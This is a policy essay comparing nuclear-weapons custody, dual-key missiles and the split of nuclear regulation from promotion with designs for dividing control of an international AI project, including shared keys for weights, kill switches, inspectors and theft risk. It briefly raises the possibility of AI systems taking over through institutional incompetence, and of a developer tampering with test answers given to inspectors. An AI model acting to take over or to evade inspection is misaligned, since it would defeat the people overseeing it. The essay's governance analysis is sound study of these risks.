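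In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, American bombers were in Europe but their bombs were still in the United States. The defense secretary, James Forrestal, asked President Truman to hand the stockpile over to the military. Truman refused, and said publicly that custody of atomic weapons was a proper function of the civil authorities.

But the commission did not have enough staff to do the job itself. By 1950 the storage site called Baker had eleven commission employees and about 500 servicemen, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons under the commission's supervision. Bradbury's main argument no longer held, because the military had learned to maintain the bombs by doing it for the commission.

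After the Korean War began in 1950, Truman let the armed forces store bombs without their nuclear cores in Britain, on Guam and on an aircraft carrier. This was a physical form of component splitting, with the forces holding most of each bomb and the Atomic Energy Commission holding the core that made it work. In April 1951 Truman also sent a small number of cores to Guam. Gordon Dean, the commission's chairman, had heard about the military's request indirectly, and Truman had made up his mind by the time they met. At least one commissioner already considered the commission's custody "an empty concept." In 1953 President Eisenhower released enough cores for about half the bombs the forces held without them.

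Eisenhower tried to keep the largest weapons, above 600 kilotons, under the Atomic Energy Commission even on military bases and ships, so the commission had to send civilian custodians to sea. The Pentagon complained that a civilian on board, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. In 1956 the two sides agreed to make the ship's captain the commission's representative. The commission still had custody on paper, but it now exercised it through a military officer, even though civilian custody was meant to keep the weapons out of military hands.

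A practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays in transferring weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission to the military. In April 1956, Eisenhower approved the automatic transfer of every finished weapon in a defence emergency, which certain military commanders could declare without asking him first. In 1959 he gave the armed forces custody of all the weapons at their bases and on their ships, about 82% of the stockpile. By the mid-1960s only about 6% remained with the commission, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed transferring those too, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson agreed in February 1967.

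The argument from readiness became stronger as the weapons changed. Getting a core to a bomber could take hours, which left time for a civilian custodian to hand it over. Missiles in silos and submarines had to be ready within minutes, with their warheads already attached. Newer bombs also had their cores built in, so the commission no longer had a separate part to keep.

Congress had let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it, so the transfers could go on for two decades without any change to the law. An AI treaty that let the board release model weights to a member's army in an emergency could lose its separate custodian in the same way.

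An office of the department that won the argument wrote this history, which describes the ending as harmonious. Critics of the military might tell the story differently, but the presidential orders and dates would be the same. Civilian control may not have declined as much as civilian custody did. The president still decided whether to use the bombs, apart from some authority that Eisenhower delegated in advance for air defence. In 1962 the government also began fitting weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that open only with a code from higher up the chain of command. These restored some protection against unauthorised use without the delay of going through a separate custodian.

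### Two keys for sixty missiles

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, before the United States had intercontinental missiles ready. The Americans were already negotiating to put shorter-range Thor missiles in Britain, and Sputnik made them hurry. According to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, they had at first wanted American crews, which would have been unpopular in Britain, and American law required the warheads to stay under American control.

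Under the agreement of February 1958, published as the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain would own the missiles and provide the sites and crews, while the United States would keep full ownership, custody and control of the warheads. The two governments would decide jointly whether to launch. The defence minister, Duncan Sandys, promised the House of Commons that this meant a "joint positive decision" (Hansard, 1958), so neither government could treat the other's silence as consent.

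*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how Britain and the United States divided control of nuclear missiles. Launch orders would travel down separate British and American chains of command to the same missile site, where a Royal Air Force (RAF) officer and an American officer each had a key. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, so neither officer could launch an armed missile alone. An RAF crew could have fired the missile without the American key, but the warhead would have been unarmed.

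Outside the control panel, the British veto was stronger than the American one. Twigge and Scott think it virtually inconceivable that the United States could have overridden the British, because only one American took part in a launch and he would have needed an RAF crew to cooperate. But the Thors never had permissive action links, and a British crew might just possibly have found a way to arm the warhead. In 1960 an RAF officer did so by accident when he leaned on the American keyway, and technicians had to correct the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses.

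The need for readiness also weakened this division of control. The original plan was to store the warheads separately under American guard and fit them in a crisis. Preparing a missile would have taken 57 hours with a warhead from the central store or 24 hours with one from the main bases, compared with 15 minutes if the warhead was already attached. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a major Soviet attack, and in May 1960 the decision was made to fit the warheads permanently. Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, was warned that this made exclusive American custody meaningless. The only real control the Americans still had was one of the two keys, and Britain, which held the other, could claim custody on the same grounds.

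The keys controlled little besides the launch. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the head of Britain's Bomber Command, Sir Kenneth Cross, had 59 of the 60 missiles brought to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. The American officers at the sites would have known, but that step did not require their key. Similarly, a state that could not run a shared AI model alone might still move it, connect it to weapons or prepare it for an attack, unless each of those steps also needed the other states' consent.

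The first Thor squadron became operational in June 1959, and the last missiles came off duty in August 1963. They were retired because they were expensive and stood in the open, where a Soviet first strike could easily destroy them, not because of a dispute over the keys. Dual control had lasted four years without any known attempt to break it. That is encouraging, but the two governments were close allies and neither wanted to launch during that time, so the period doesn't show what would have happened if one had wanted to launch and the other had refused.

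### A promoter that regulated itself

The Atomic Energy Commission, which was losing custody of U.S. nuclear weapons, also oversaw civilian nuclear power, where too few of its responsibilities were divided. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, and Congress told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it.

The conflict appeared within two years. In 1956 the commission's own safety advisers found that they had too little information to be sure that Fermi, an experimental reactor planned near Detroit, would be safe there. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and at first refused to publish the advice. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the advisory committee in law and requiring it to publish its reports on reactors. In October 1966 part of Fermi's core melted, but no one outside the plant was harmed.

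The commission also tried to separate regulation from development internally. From 1961 its director of regulation reported directly to the commissioners, instead of to the general manager in charge of building reactors. But the same five commissioners still oversaw both, and the division that developed reactors still controlled most of the research on their safety, so the regulators depended on the developers for evidence that might delay the developers' projects. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, critics showed that some of the commission's own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work as intended. The chair, Dixy Lee Ray, then took safety research away from the developers.

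By that time environmentalists and much of the industry were dissatisfied with the commission, and the oil embargo of 1973 had persuaded politicians that the country needed a larger agency for energy research. Under the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration, soon part of the new Department of Energy, took over reactor development and weapons production. The NRC got its own research office, so it no longer had to ask the developers for their results.

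The two bodies have stayed separate for more than fifty years, longer than any of the other divisions described here, but attitudes changed more slowly. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, many of whose staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission. Politicians can also press a separate regulator to be more helpful to industry. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to say in its mission statement that it would not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear power. The next year President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within eighteen months and dismissed one of its commissioners.

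The 1974 division also left out weapons production, the most secret part of the work. The agency that built the warheads continued to police safety at its own plants, several of which badly contaminated their surroundings. Congress created an outside safety board for the plants in 1988, but the board could only make recommendations. An AI authority could easily end up with the same gap if an independent body reviewed the products it sells but nobody outside the laboratory reviewed its military work or the models it uses in-house.

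| Division | Main purpose | How long it lasted | What ended or preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An international authority's plants, spread over many countries | To make seizure pointless | It never began | The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on penalties, inspection or who would disarm first |
| Bombs with a civilian commission, their use with the armed forces | Civilian control | 1947 to 1967, but largely nominal by the late 1950s | The need for readiness, new weapon designs and a president who could order transfers |
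| Thor missiles with Britain, their warheads with the United States | Joint consent to launch | 1959 to 1963 | Each side held a part the other needed, until the missiles became obsolete |
| Nuclear regulation apart from promotion | Safety decisions free of the developers' interests | 1975 to the present | Separate leadership, staff and research, under a law that only Congress can repeal |

### Plutonium can't be copied

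The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, which a huge wartime project had taken two years to produce. Even in April 1947 the United States had only about 13 bombs. If somebody steals fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion, the owner has less of it, and careful accounts should reveal the loss. An AI model can be stolen by copying it, which leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive that a visitor could carry in a pocket.

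A strategic balance would work differently for AI than for nuclear material. A state that seized a fifth of the world's bomb material would have only that fifth. But if five states each hosted a data centre with a complete copy of a model, any one of them could get the entire model by seizing the centre it hosted. The other four would still have their copies, so the seizure would not disarm them. However, the state that seized its centre could run the model outside their control and without the rules they had all agreed on.

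Its strength would then depend on its chips, which resemble fissile material much more closely than weights do, because they can't be copied like files. The 1946 plan is therefore a better guide to where to put data centres than to how to guard weights. Intelsat for AGI is badly designed by that plan's standard. It would put half the project's compute in the United States, so if the United States seized the compute it hosted, it would have as much as the other eight founders combined. If each founder hosted a ninth, one that broke away would face eight times its own share.

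Spreading chips evenly would still give less protection than the consultants of 1946 hoped for. Under their plan, the authority would own every plant that could make bomb material. But companies own most of the chips that can run a dangerous model, and these chips also run ordinary businesses. Any government would find it hard to transfer them all to an international body, and there is no way to denature a chip so that it can only do harmless work.

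The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. But the Soviet Union still had to build a reactor and produce the plutonium, and it didn't test a bomb until four years after Nagasaki. Stolen AI model weights would save a rival much more work, since they are the finished product. However, the advantage might not last as long, because a stolen model could be out of date within a year, while plutonium keeps for thousands of years.

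Another advantage of weights is that their owners can encrypt them. A threshold key can make a stored model unusable until six governments agree, which nobody can do with plutonium. Thor missiles had only the weaker protection of two keys and a warhead in the custody of one American officer. The comparison breaks down once the model is running, because a Thor needed its keys for a single act that both governments hoped never to carry out, while people would use a successful AI model all day. If the model also defended the members' computer networks against attacks that unfold in minutes, officials would soon argue, as the Pentagon did, that there was no time to ask a separate custodian. The Pentagon was arguably right, and these officials might be too.

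The commission lost its bombs and had to give up regulating reactors because of who had the staff, who controlled the research and who could change the arrangement alone. These causes have little to do with whether anyone can copy the technology, so the two histories apply more directly to AI than the plan for international plants does. They also suggest that it is risky to start with an undivided authority and promise to separate its functions later. The United States took twenty years to separate the regulation of civilian reactors from their promotion, and did so after public hearings and a partial meltdown had shown what was wrong. The nuclear developers could not stop Congress from dividing them, but a project that had already built superintelligence might be able to.

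## What does division cost in security, speed and competence?

The American armed forces won custody of the country's atomic bombs largely because having a separate custodian slowed them down. Officials in a divided AI project would also complain about delays. The project would need more staff and buildings than an undivided one, and some ways of dividing it would make the model easier to steal.

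### Nine copies or nine shares

How division affects security depends on what each site holds. Suppose, for illustration, that nine states each guard one site, and that thieves have a 10% chance of breaking into each, whatever happens at the others. A project with a single site would have a 10% chance of losing its weights. If all nine sites held a full copy, thieves would need to break into only one, and their chance of success would be 61%. If each site instead held one of nine shares of a key, and any six shares were enough to use it, thieves would need to break into six sites, and their chance would fall to about 0.006%.

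A shared key also reduces the risk from a careless member. Thieves could steal a full copy from the worst-guarded site alone, but if that site held only one share, they would still need five more.

A shared key can be available more often than one held by a single state, although the usual objection is that it will often be unavailable when the project needs it. Suppose each state is unwilling or unable to act 20% of the time, because of an election, a cyberattack or a quarrel over trade. At least four of the nine would then be missing 8.6% of the time, and the rest couldn't unlock the model. That is a real drawback, but a single state holding the whole key would be missing 20% of the time. A rule that required all nine would fail 87% of the time.

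Kill switches have the opposite problem, because each extra holder adds another person who might misuse one. If any founder can stop the project alone, and each has a 5% chance of misusing that power, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 37%. The next table adds the chance that too few founders would act in a real emergency, again assuming that each fails to act 20% of the time.

| Founders needed to stop the project | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance that too few act in an emergency |
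|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | Practically nil |
| Two | At most 7% | 0.002% |
| Four | At most 0.06% | 0.3% |

On these numbers, requiring a second founder removes most of the danger of misuse and has almost no downside. But the last column is the least believable, because the evidence in an emergency would probably be ambiguous and all nine governments might hesitate for the same reason.

### One flaw in several locks

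The calculation for thieves also assumes that break-ins are independent, but the nine states might buy their equipment from a few manufacturers. If three manufacturers each supplied three states, and thieves had a 10% chance of finding a flaw in any one manufacturer's product, they would have a 2.8% chance of finding flaws in at least two products and so getting at least six shares. That is more than 400 times the earlier figure. If all nine states bought the same product, the chance would be 10%, and the shared key would protect the weights no better than a single site.

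The founders could insist on different suppliers and separately written software, but this would cost more, and each design would need its own experts to check it. They also couldn't make everything different, since the nine systems have to work together to use the key. They could still install software updates in a few countries at a time, so that a compromised update wouldn't reach all nine at once.

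A larger problem is that these odds apply only to a stored model. Once the weights are in use in an ordinary data centre, thieves can steal them by attacking the centre, without needing the key. With one centre the risk is back to 10%, with two it is 19%, and with nine it is 61% again. Chips that keep the weights encrypted would reduce these risks, but it is hard to estimate by how much.

The founders should run the model in as few places as possible to guard against thieves, but this conflicts with the need to spread the computing power over many countries in case a host tries to seize it. They could do both by spreading the chips widely and loading the newest model at only one or two sites, though those sites would then be the obvious ones to seize.

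Whether an international project is less secure depends on the alternative. Forethought expects information security to be harder than in a project run by the US government alone, because more actors are involved, but it also expects that more government involvement could improve security compared with private companies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that developers may be unable to protect model weights from determined states without government help. An AI company that is already losing secrets to foreign spies might gain more security from nine governments' protection than it loses by admitting their officials.

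### A reactor built in pieces

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, is the best-known project that states have divided by component. According to ITER (2026), Europe covers almost half the construction costs, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States share the rest equally. Nuclear Engineering International reports that nine-tenths of the contributions come as finished components, systems or buildings rather than cash. Each member therefore gains factories and expertise, and the central organisation has to fit the pieces together.

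The ITER fusion reactor is very late and far over budget. It was due to start running on deuterium and tritium, the fuel its main experiments need, in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*. The schedule in ITER (2024) moved this stage from 2035 to 2039, and full magnetic energy from 2033 to 2036. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that operation would begin in 2034 instead of 2025, at an extra cost of €5 billion. BNN Bloomberg (2024) put the original budget at about $5 billion and the budget before this latest increase at more than $22 billion.

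Nobody can give an exact total for ITER's cost. *ITER's new project baseline*, from the Polish plasma-physics institute IFPiLM, explains that contributions in kind make the cost difficult to estimate. A government that supplies a magnet knows what the magnet cost, but it doesn't need to tell the others.

Dividing the work caused only some of this. No one had built such a machine before, the pandemic disrupted deliveries, and in 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly over concerns about radiation shielding. Barabaschi (2025), ITER's director-general, describes repairs to cooling pipes and to the joints between sections of the reactor vessel, and a single country could have made those mistakes too. Other problems came from the division itself. Russia's invasion of Ukraine complicated the supply of critical components from Russian factories, as Energy Connects' *Biggest Fusion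 Energy Reactor Faces More Delays, Higher Costs* reported in 2023. If Russia had held one-ninth of a working AI model, its partners might have lost the use of the whole model in the week of the invasion.

ITER has run better since Barabaschi reorganised it, reviewed its main contracts and repaired relations with the regulator. ITER (2025) announced that the project was somewhat ahead of schedule and had spent less than planned, but this was relative to the 2024 schedule, which had just pushed its deadlines back by several years. In June 2026 its council praised the progress and announced no new dates. Russia is still a member, so a divided project can evidently survive a war that sets some members against another.

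AI developers couldn't accept delays this long, since a model that arrived thirteen years late would be worthless. But they could avoid ITER's method. Intelsat's members mostly contributed money and bought satellites from competing contractors, and their first satellite was in orbit within a year of the founding agreements. The draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" allows contributions in money or in kind. The founders would be wise to insist on money wherever they can, and to accept a contribution in kind only when a member's physical possession of it is itself the safeguard.

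### What each partner adds to the bill

Governments have also developed many weapons together. Under a rule of thumb associated with Keith Hartley, a British defence economist, the total development cost rises with the square root of the number of partners. A project with four partners therefore costs twice as much as a national one, and each partner pays half of what it would have paid alone. With nine partners, the project costs three times as much, and each pays a third.

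The British National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001) compared the estimated cost of five joint programmes with that of a national alternative, and its figures fit the rule well.

| Programme | Partners | Joint cost as a share of national cost | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141% | 141% |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143% | 141% |
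| Tornado aircraft | 3 | 161% | 173% |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179% | 173% |
| Eurofighter aircraft | 4 | 196% | 200% |

There are only five cases, and none has more than four partners. All the figures are estimates made when governments approved the programmes, and no one can check them because nobody built the national alternatives.

Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States would invest in proportion to its 52% of the equity. If the rule did hold for nine founders, the joint project would cost three times as much as an American one, and the American share would be 156% of the cost of going it alone. The US would save money only if the joint project cost less than about 1.9 times as much as an American one. Forethought counts cost-sharing among the reasons for the US to join. It gives that reason most weight if American leaders expect AI to be only about as important as electricity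 or the internet, which it thinks is more likely than their expecting an intelligence explosion. In that case, a large increase in cost from division could make the plan fail.

The penalty would probably be smaller than that, because the extra cost comes largely from duplication that an AI project could avoid. Economics Observatory's *Global defence spending* explains that each partner in a joint aircraft wants its own assembly line and a share of the advanced technology, and that the partners also end up with duplicate flight-test centres. Hartley's *The Economics of Smart Defense* adds duplicate organisations that buy the equipment and manage the work. A board that hired one company to train a model would avoid most of this duplication. A project that split the model's weights among nine countries would bring much of it back, because each country would need its own data centre, guards and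 engineers.

The record on delays is less discouraging. Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, found no evidence that having more partners lengthened development, although their sample was small and their data were poor. Smith (2022), in *Defence Acquisition and Procurement*, notes that major weapons tend to arrive late and over budget anyway, partly because everyone involved has reasons to be optimistic at the start, so it would be unfair to blame every overrun on foreign partners. The British auditors attributed only £145 million of a £1.3 billion net overrun to cooperation, which they called 2%, though it is closer to 11%. Most of the £145 million came from redefining the Eurofighter after Germany became worried about its cost.

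Partners may also have to pay for influence. Britain paid half the cost of defining the TRACER project so that it would have an equal say, although it needed only 316 vehicles and the US needed between 1,000 and 1,500. New Zealand could never pay an equal share of an AI project's costs, so its equal key would matter even more.

Two defence practices could keep the cost of division down. Four European countries, including Britain, set up a joint procurement agency that balances each country's share of the work over many programmes instead of within each one. AI partners could do something similar, with the Netherlands getting its share in lithography machines and Japan in chip materials. Sharing knowledge is also far cheaper than building together. The British defence ministry valued the research it received through exchanges at about £280 million a year, and getting it cost little more than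 sending its own results in return. The valuation relied on its experts' subjective judgement, but sharing is also cheaper for AI safety research, which states could exchange widely without building anything jointly.

### Training across oceans

Spreading an AI project over nine countries also slows computation. The size of the slowdown depends on whether each country holds part of the model or a full copy. The estimates below use round numbers and leave out congestion, repairs and extra engineering, so real delays would be longer.

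Suppose each of the nine founding countries held one part of the model, and messages travelled 8,000 kilometres between neighbouring parts. Light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, so each message would take at least 40 milliseconds and a trip round all nine countries at least 360. A chatbot needs one such trip for every token, so a 1,000-token answer would take at least six minutes. Developers could shorten this with a standard technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. The system could also serve many users at once, because Canada could start on one request while Japan worked on another. The delay might be acceptable to scientists running an overnight analysis, but not to a team defending a power grid against hackers.

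Training suffers less from distance because each step processes millions of tokens together. Passing the activations along the chain and the gradients back would add about two-thirds of a second, or 3%, to a 20-second step. The traffic would be large but manageable. A three-month run on 20 trillion tokens processes about 2.6 million tokens a second. If each token needed 16,000 two-byte numbers, about 82 gigabytes a second would cross each border in each direction, less than 1% of what a modern undersea cable can carry. Regularly changing the parts, as Long and colleagues propose, added only 0.1% to the traffic in their tests.

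Reliability would probably be a bigger problem. If each of nine sites were down 1% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would be down 8.6% of the time, and a three-month run would take eight or nine days longer. The founders could keep a spare copy of each part in another country, but thieves would then have a second place to steal it from.

The alternative is to give every site a full copy of the model and a different portion of the training data, then combine what the sites have learned. Google has trained a single model across several of its own data centres in this general way. The sites don't need constant contact. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before comparing results. In the first tests, on small models, this worked about as well as constant exchange and needed some 500 times less communication.

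So distance need not be a serious obstacle to training. But the method that works best over long distances puts a readable copy of the weights in every country. In the earlier illustration, that arrangement had a 61% chance of losing the weights. It also gives every member state a model it can run alone. Founders who want to limit one another would have to accept the slower chain, or train the model in one place and divide it afterwards.

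### Inspectors who can't follow the work

Division also leaves each body with less expertise. Forethought worries that the bureaucracy of an international project could lead to incompetence, which could even end in AI systems taking over. So division, which is meant to stop people from misusing the model, might make an accident more likely.

*Competence versus control* (Abbott and colleagues, 2020) offers a general theory of this problem. Most governing is indirect, through intermediaries such as agencies and contractors. Abbott and colleagues think an intermediary's power is a more fundamental obstacle to controlling it than the one many economists would point to, which is that it knows more than its employer. A competent intermediary has leverage because it can deliver results or cause trouble that nobody else can. Governments can reduce this leverage by controlling the intermediary tightly,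 but tight control also makes it less competent. Rittberger (2024), in *The competence-control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, calls this dilemma an inherent feature of indirect governance.

The founders of an AI project would have to trade competence against control with both their contractor and their inspectors. If they let the contractor choose its own staff and experiments, they would get a better model but a contractor they would find hard to dismiss. If nine governments had to approve each experiment, the best engineers would probably leave. Unskilled inspectors might pass a dangerous model, or block a safe one because they didn't understand it. Skilled inspectors would gain leverage over the project, since it couldn't release anything without them.

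Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." A former OECD official who quotes him in IPS Journal accepts the challenge and proposes choosing the institution's tasks first, then providing the money and skilled staff they require, including an independent group of technical experts.

Better reporting would help inspectors who have no frontier model of their own. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the technical teams will be the first to notice a new danger, so they should have to report to inspectors. Reports would be due at regular intervals, whenever a model shows one of a list of capabilities, and whenever "effective compute" grows by a set amount. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's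 at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, inspectors would get six reports if one were due at every doubling, but two if one were due at every sixfold increase.

Urgent warnings need a faster route. In 1959 American intelligence agencies set up a system called CRITIC, which sends the most important news straight to the president and other leaders. Within a year it had cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Nine governments could receive the same message at once, so dividing the authority needn't delay the warning, though it would delay their response.

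Inspectors could also use the project's models without having the weights, by sending tests to a copy on the project's computers. The developer might then tamper with the answers. As a precaution, the inspectors could choose an older model they had already examined, freeze it, and use it to help test the new one. The older model would be less capable than the new one, but they would have better reasons to trust it.

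### When nobody has to answer

Suppose the project releases a model that helps criminals shut down hospitals in several countries. The contractor says it built what the board ordered. The board says it relied on the inspectors, who ran every test in their mandate. The six founders who unlocked the weights say they trusted the board and the inspectors. These excuses might all be true, leaving no one clearly responsible, whereas the director of an undivided project would at least have had to resign.

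The former OECD official writing in IPS Journal anticipated a similar problem at the Security Council's meeting on AI, where many members said the Council shouldn't intrude on the work of other UN agencies. The official writes that "when everyone is in charge, no one is", and contrasts AI with banking, where the Basel Committee brings together officials who do much the same job in their own countries. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies, so it isn't clear whom a government should send to an international AI body.

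Shared responsibility can make people less careful even before anything goes wrong. Suppose an inspector working alone catches 80% of dangerous faults. If a second inspector joins and both relax so much that each catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, assuming their misses are independent, so the project pays for two inspectors and catches fewer faults than it did with one. Independent inspectors are still worth having, but somebody needs to check how well each of them works alone, for example by planting faults.

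The founders could narrow the accountability gap by naming one person or body to answer for each decision, even when others must consent to it. They could publish how each government voted and why. They could also copy the body that monitors the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, which approves country assessments by consensus minus one, so a single objector can't block a report. In an AI project, a report criticizing the host would then need every other member's agreement but not the host's. This wouldn't punish the host, but it would keep the host from using shared decisions to avoid blame.

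### Fewer shared decisions

To limit delay, MacAskill would share only a few major decisions, such as the model's basic aims, its deployment and the release of its weights. He would leave the rest to the American majority, partly because this allows faster decisions. The draft treaty would share more, with nine kinds of major decision, including the choice of contractor and the exclusion of members.

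The earlier illustration supports his instinct. If a six-of-nine vote fails 8.6% of the time, a project that needs three such votes a year has a 24% chance of losing at least one. With ten votes the chance is 59%, and with a hundred the project is practically certain to lose several. A project that needed joint consent for every experiment would spend much of its time waiting for ministers to approve the next one.

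But a short list works only if it covers the decisions that matter. Developers update popular models constantly, and the founders would have to decide whether each update counts as a new deployment. The list would no longer be short in practice if every update counted, but if updates were exempt, a contractor could change a model little by little until it no longer resembled the one the founders had approved. The sensible compromise is for the founders to approve limits in advance, such as a maximum score on tests of hacking ability, and to vote again only when an update exceeds them. Inspectors would then decide when a vote was necessary, which is another reason to make sure they are competent.

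The approach also lets the host country make ordinary decisions alone, so it can move quickly even if its intentions are bad. Any large training run that could produce a much stronger model probably belongs on the list of decisions that require a vote, even though voting would take time.

### If an outsider is close behind

These delays matter more if someone outside the project is racing it. Forethought says more bureaucracy could make an international project fall behind, but pooling several countries' resources could also give it a larger lead than a purely American project would have.

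We can roughly estimate how much delay the project could absorb before losing its lead. Suppose outsiders' largest training runs grow fourfold every year. If the project's runs are three times larger than theirs, as MacAskill suggests they might be, the project is nine or ten months ahead. If they are ten times larger, it is about 20 months ahead. Now suppose the founders take a month over each of six major decisions, and all work stops while they argue. Those six months would use up most of the smaller lead but less than a third of the larger one.

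An intelligence explosion would change these numbers. Forethought considers it possible that algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At that rate, an outsider making the same progress would match runs three times larger after five weeks and ten times larger after ten weeks. A month-long argument could use up nearly all of the project's lead, just when its members most needed to think carefully. The founders would have to agree on most of their answers beforehand, including what to do if an outsider caught up.

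However, a project loses its lead fastest when someone steals the model, because a thief who copies the weights doesn't have to catch up. An undivided project that saves three months on meetings but leaves its weights easier to steal may well be worse off, even in a race. Protections that cause little delay, such as shared keys for stored models and suppliers that don't all have the same flaws, are therefore still fairly well justified in a close race, but running the model in a chain through nine countries is not, unless the founders fear the host more than they fear outsiders.

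A coalition of democracies could also try to bring China in. Forethought concedes that such a coalition is less likely to include China than a UN-led project, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. If China joined, the most dangerous race might end, leaving more time for decisions and safeguards. But the members would then trust each other less, refuse their consent more often, and want the strictest and most burdensome kinds of division.

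| Kind of division | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies for building, releasing and policing | Decisions on safety, from the developer's own interests | Duplicate experts, slower responses and a risk that nobody answers for mistakes |
| Each state holds part of a running model | The full weights, from the host and from thieves at any one site | Minutes per answer, a shutdown whenever one site fails, and up to nine sets of staff and buildings |
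| Six-of-nine key to stored weights | A stored model, from theft and from any five founders | Blocked 8.6% of the time in the illustration, and no protection once the model is in ordinary use |
| Six-of-nine vote on major decisions | The model's aims and release, from one country's control | Delays that could use up the project's lead, and a host that is free to decide everything else |
| A kill switch for each founder | The other founders, from a host that seizes the project | A 37% chance of a wrongful shutdown in the illustration, or at most 7% if two must agree |
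| Data centres in several countries, each with a full copy | The project's survival, if one site is seized or destroyed | A 61% chance of theft in the illustration, and a model that each country could run alone |
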